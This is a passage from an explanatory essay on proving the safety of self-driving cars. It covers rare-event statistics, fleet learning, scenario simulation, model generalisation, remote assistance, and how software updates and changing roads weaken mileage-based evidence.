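A large fleet finds rare events sooner, and the developer can then fix the problem in every vehicle, whereas a driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. This works well for events that are only moderately rare. A fleet that drives three million miles a week encounters a kind of event that occurs once every 100 million miles about every eight months on average. For a kind that occurs once every 100 billion miles, the average wait is 640 years, and Koopman's second world contains 100,000 such kinds.

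In *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, Squair (2018) concludes from Koopman's argument that a larger fleet also meets dangerous surprises more often, noting that very rare events become visible when a developer multiplies the number of vehicles. In the second world, a fleet driving three million miles a week would have three unsafe surprises a week, almost all of them new.

A developer could respond by watching for near misses and fixing their causes before anyone is hurt. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) considers this a possible safety argument, but says it must account for one event causing failures in many vehicles together. The towed pickup in Phoenix caused failures in two Waymo taxis in this way.

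Simulation can find failures without waiting for them to happen on the road. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random testing spends most of its effort on safe situations, and raises the question of how to concentrate on the dangerous ones while still estimating how often they occur. One way is to simulate only the dangerous situation, then multiply the simulated crash rate by how often that situation occurs. Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard once in every 10,000 trips, and the automated vehicle crashes in 2% of simulations of that braking. The estimated rate of such crashes is 2% of 1 in 10,000, or one in 500,000 trips. A few thousand simulations can give this estimate, whereas driving would take millions of trips.

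The method requires someone to have thought of the situation and to know how often it occurs, so it is much better at measuring known hazards than at finding new ones. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes using generative AI and targeted training to identify and resolve rare failures. Mobileye sells driving systems, so it is describing its own product. Generated scenes could include combinations that no engineer would have listed, but they may also look or behave unlike anything on a real road.

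Models that generalise are a better answer to Koopman, because they leave a developer fewer kinds to fix one by one. His calculation assumes that each fix removes only the kind that prompted it. If each of the thousand fixes in the second world also covered 49 unseen kinds, with no overlap, the developer would eliminate half of all surprises instead of 1%. A detector that recognised any solid object in the lane could cover sofas, ladders and tree stumps together. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan tests this ability, and scores have risen quickly.

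How far models generalise is still uncertain. A 59% success rate on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes suggests that research models, at least, generalise only partly. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* argues from a simplified mathematical model that learning slows down when rare situations form a heavy tail and several responses to a situation can be correct. It also conjectures that deep networks do worse than this simplified model predicts.

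A vehicle can also request remote assistance when it does not recognise something. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" of such cases and urges the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. Like a general obstacle detector, it covers many kinds of surprise at once. But the vehicle has to detect the problem in time to stop, and the person who responds has to give the right answer, whereas the Waymo agent in the Austin school bus case gave a wrong one.

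### When software and roads change

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that trials are independent and have the same probability of failure, but driving meets neither condition well.

Developers change the software every few weeks. At three million miles a week, a fleet would need about 92 weeks to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. If the developer released new software every month, the latest version would have driven only about 13 million of them. Even without a death, that version's record would rule out only death rates above one per 4.3 million miles, about 21 times the human rate.

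This is too strict if most of the software stays the same, because the earlier miles are still relevant. But a small change can create a new failure, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. A developer who wants to count the earlier miles therefore has to show that the new version behaves at least as well in the situations those miles covered.

Trips are also less independent than they look. Uber's 50,000 trips passed the same junctions and the same median, so they were much weaker evidence about any other street. Trips can also share weather. Suppose 1,000 taxis each make a trip in each of ten storms, and none of them drives into a flood. Treating these as 10,000 independent trials puts an upper limit on the failure rate of about one trip in 3,300. But if flooding depends mainly on the storm, there were effectively only ten trials, and the record is consistent with taxis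 getting into trouble in as many as 26% of storms.

The Good–Turing estimate has a similar weakness, because it assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones. When a fleet enters a city with snow or starts using freeways, its old log contains little information about what is new there. Streets also change in places where the fleet already drives. A log from 2015 would contain almost no shared electric scooters, however many miles it covered. A developer therefore needs to recalculate the estimate from recent driving in each place.
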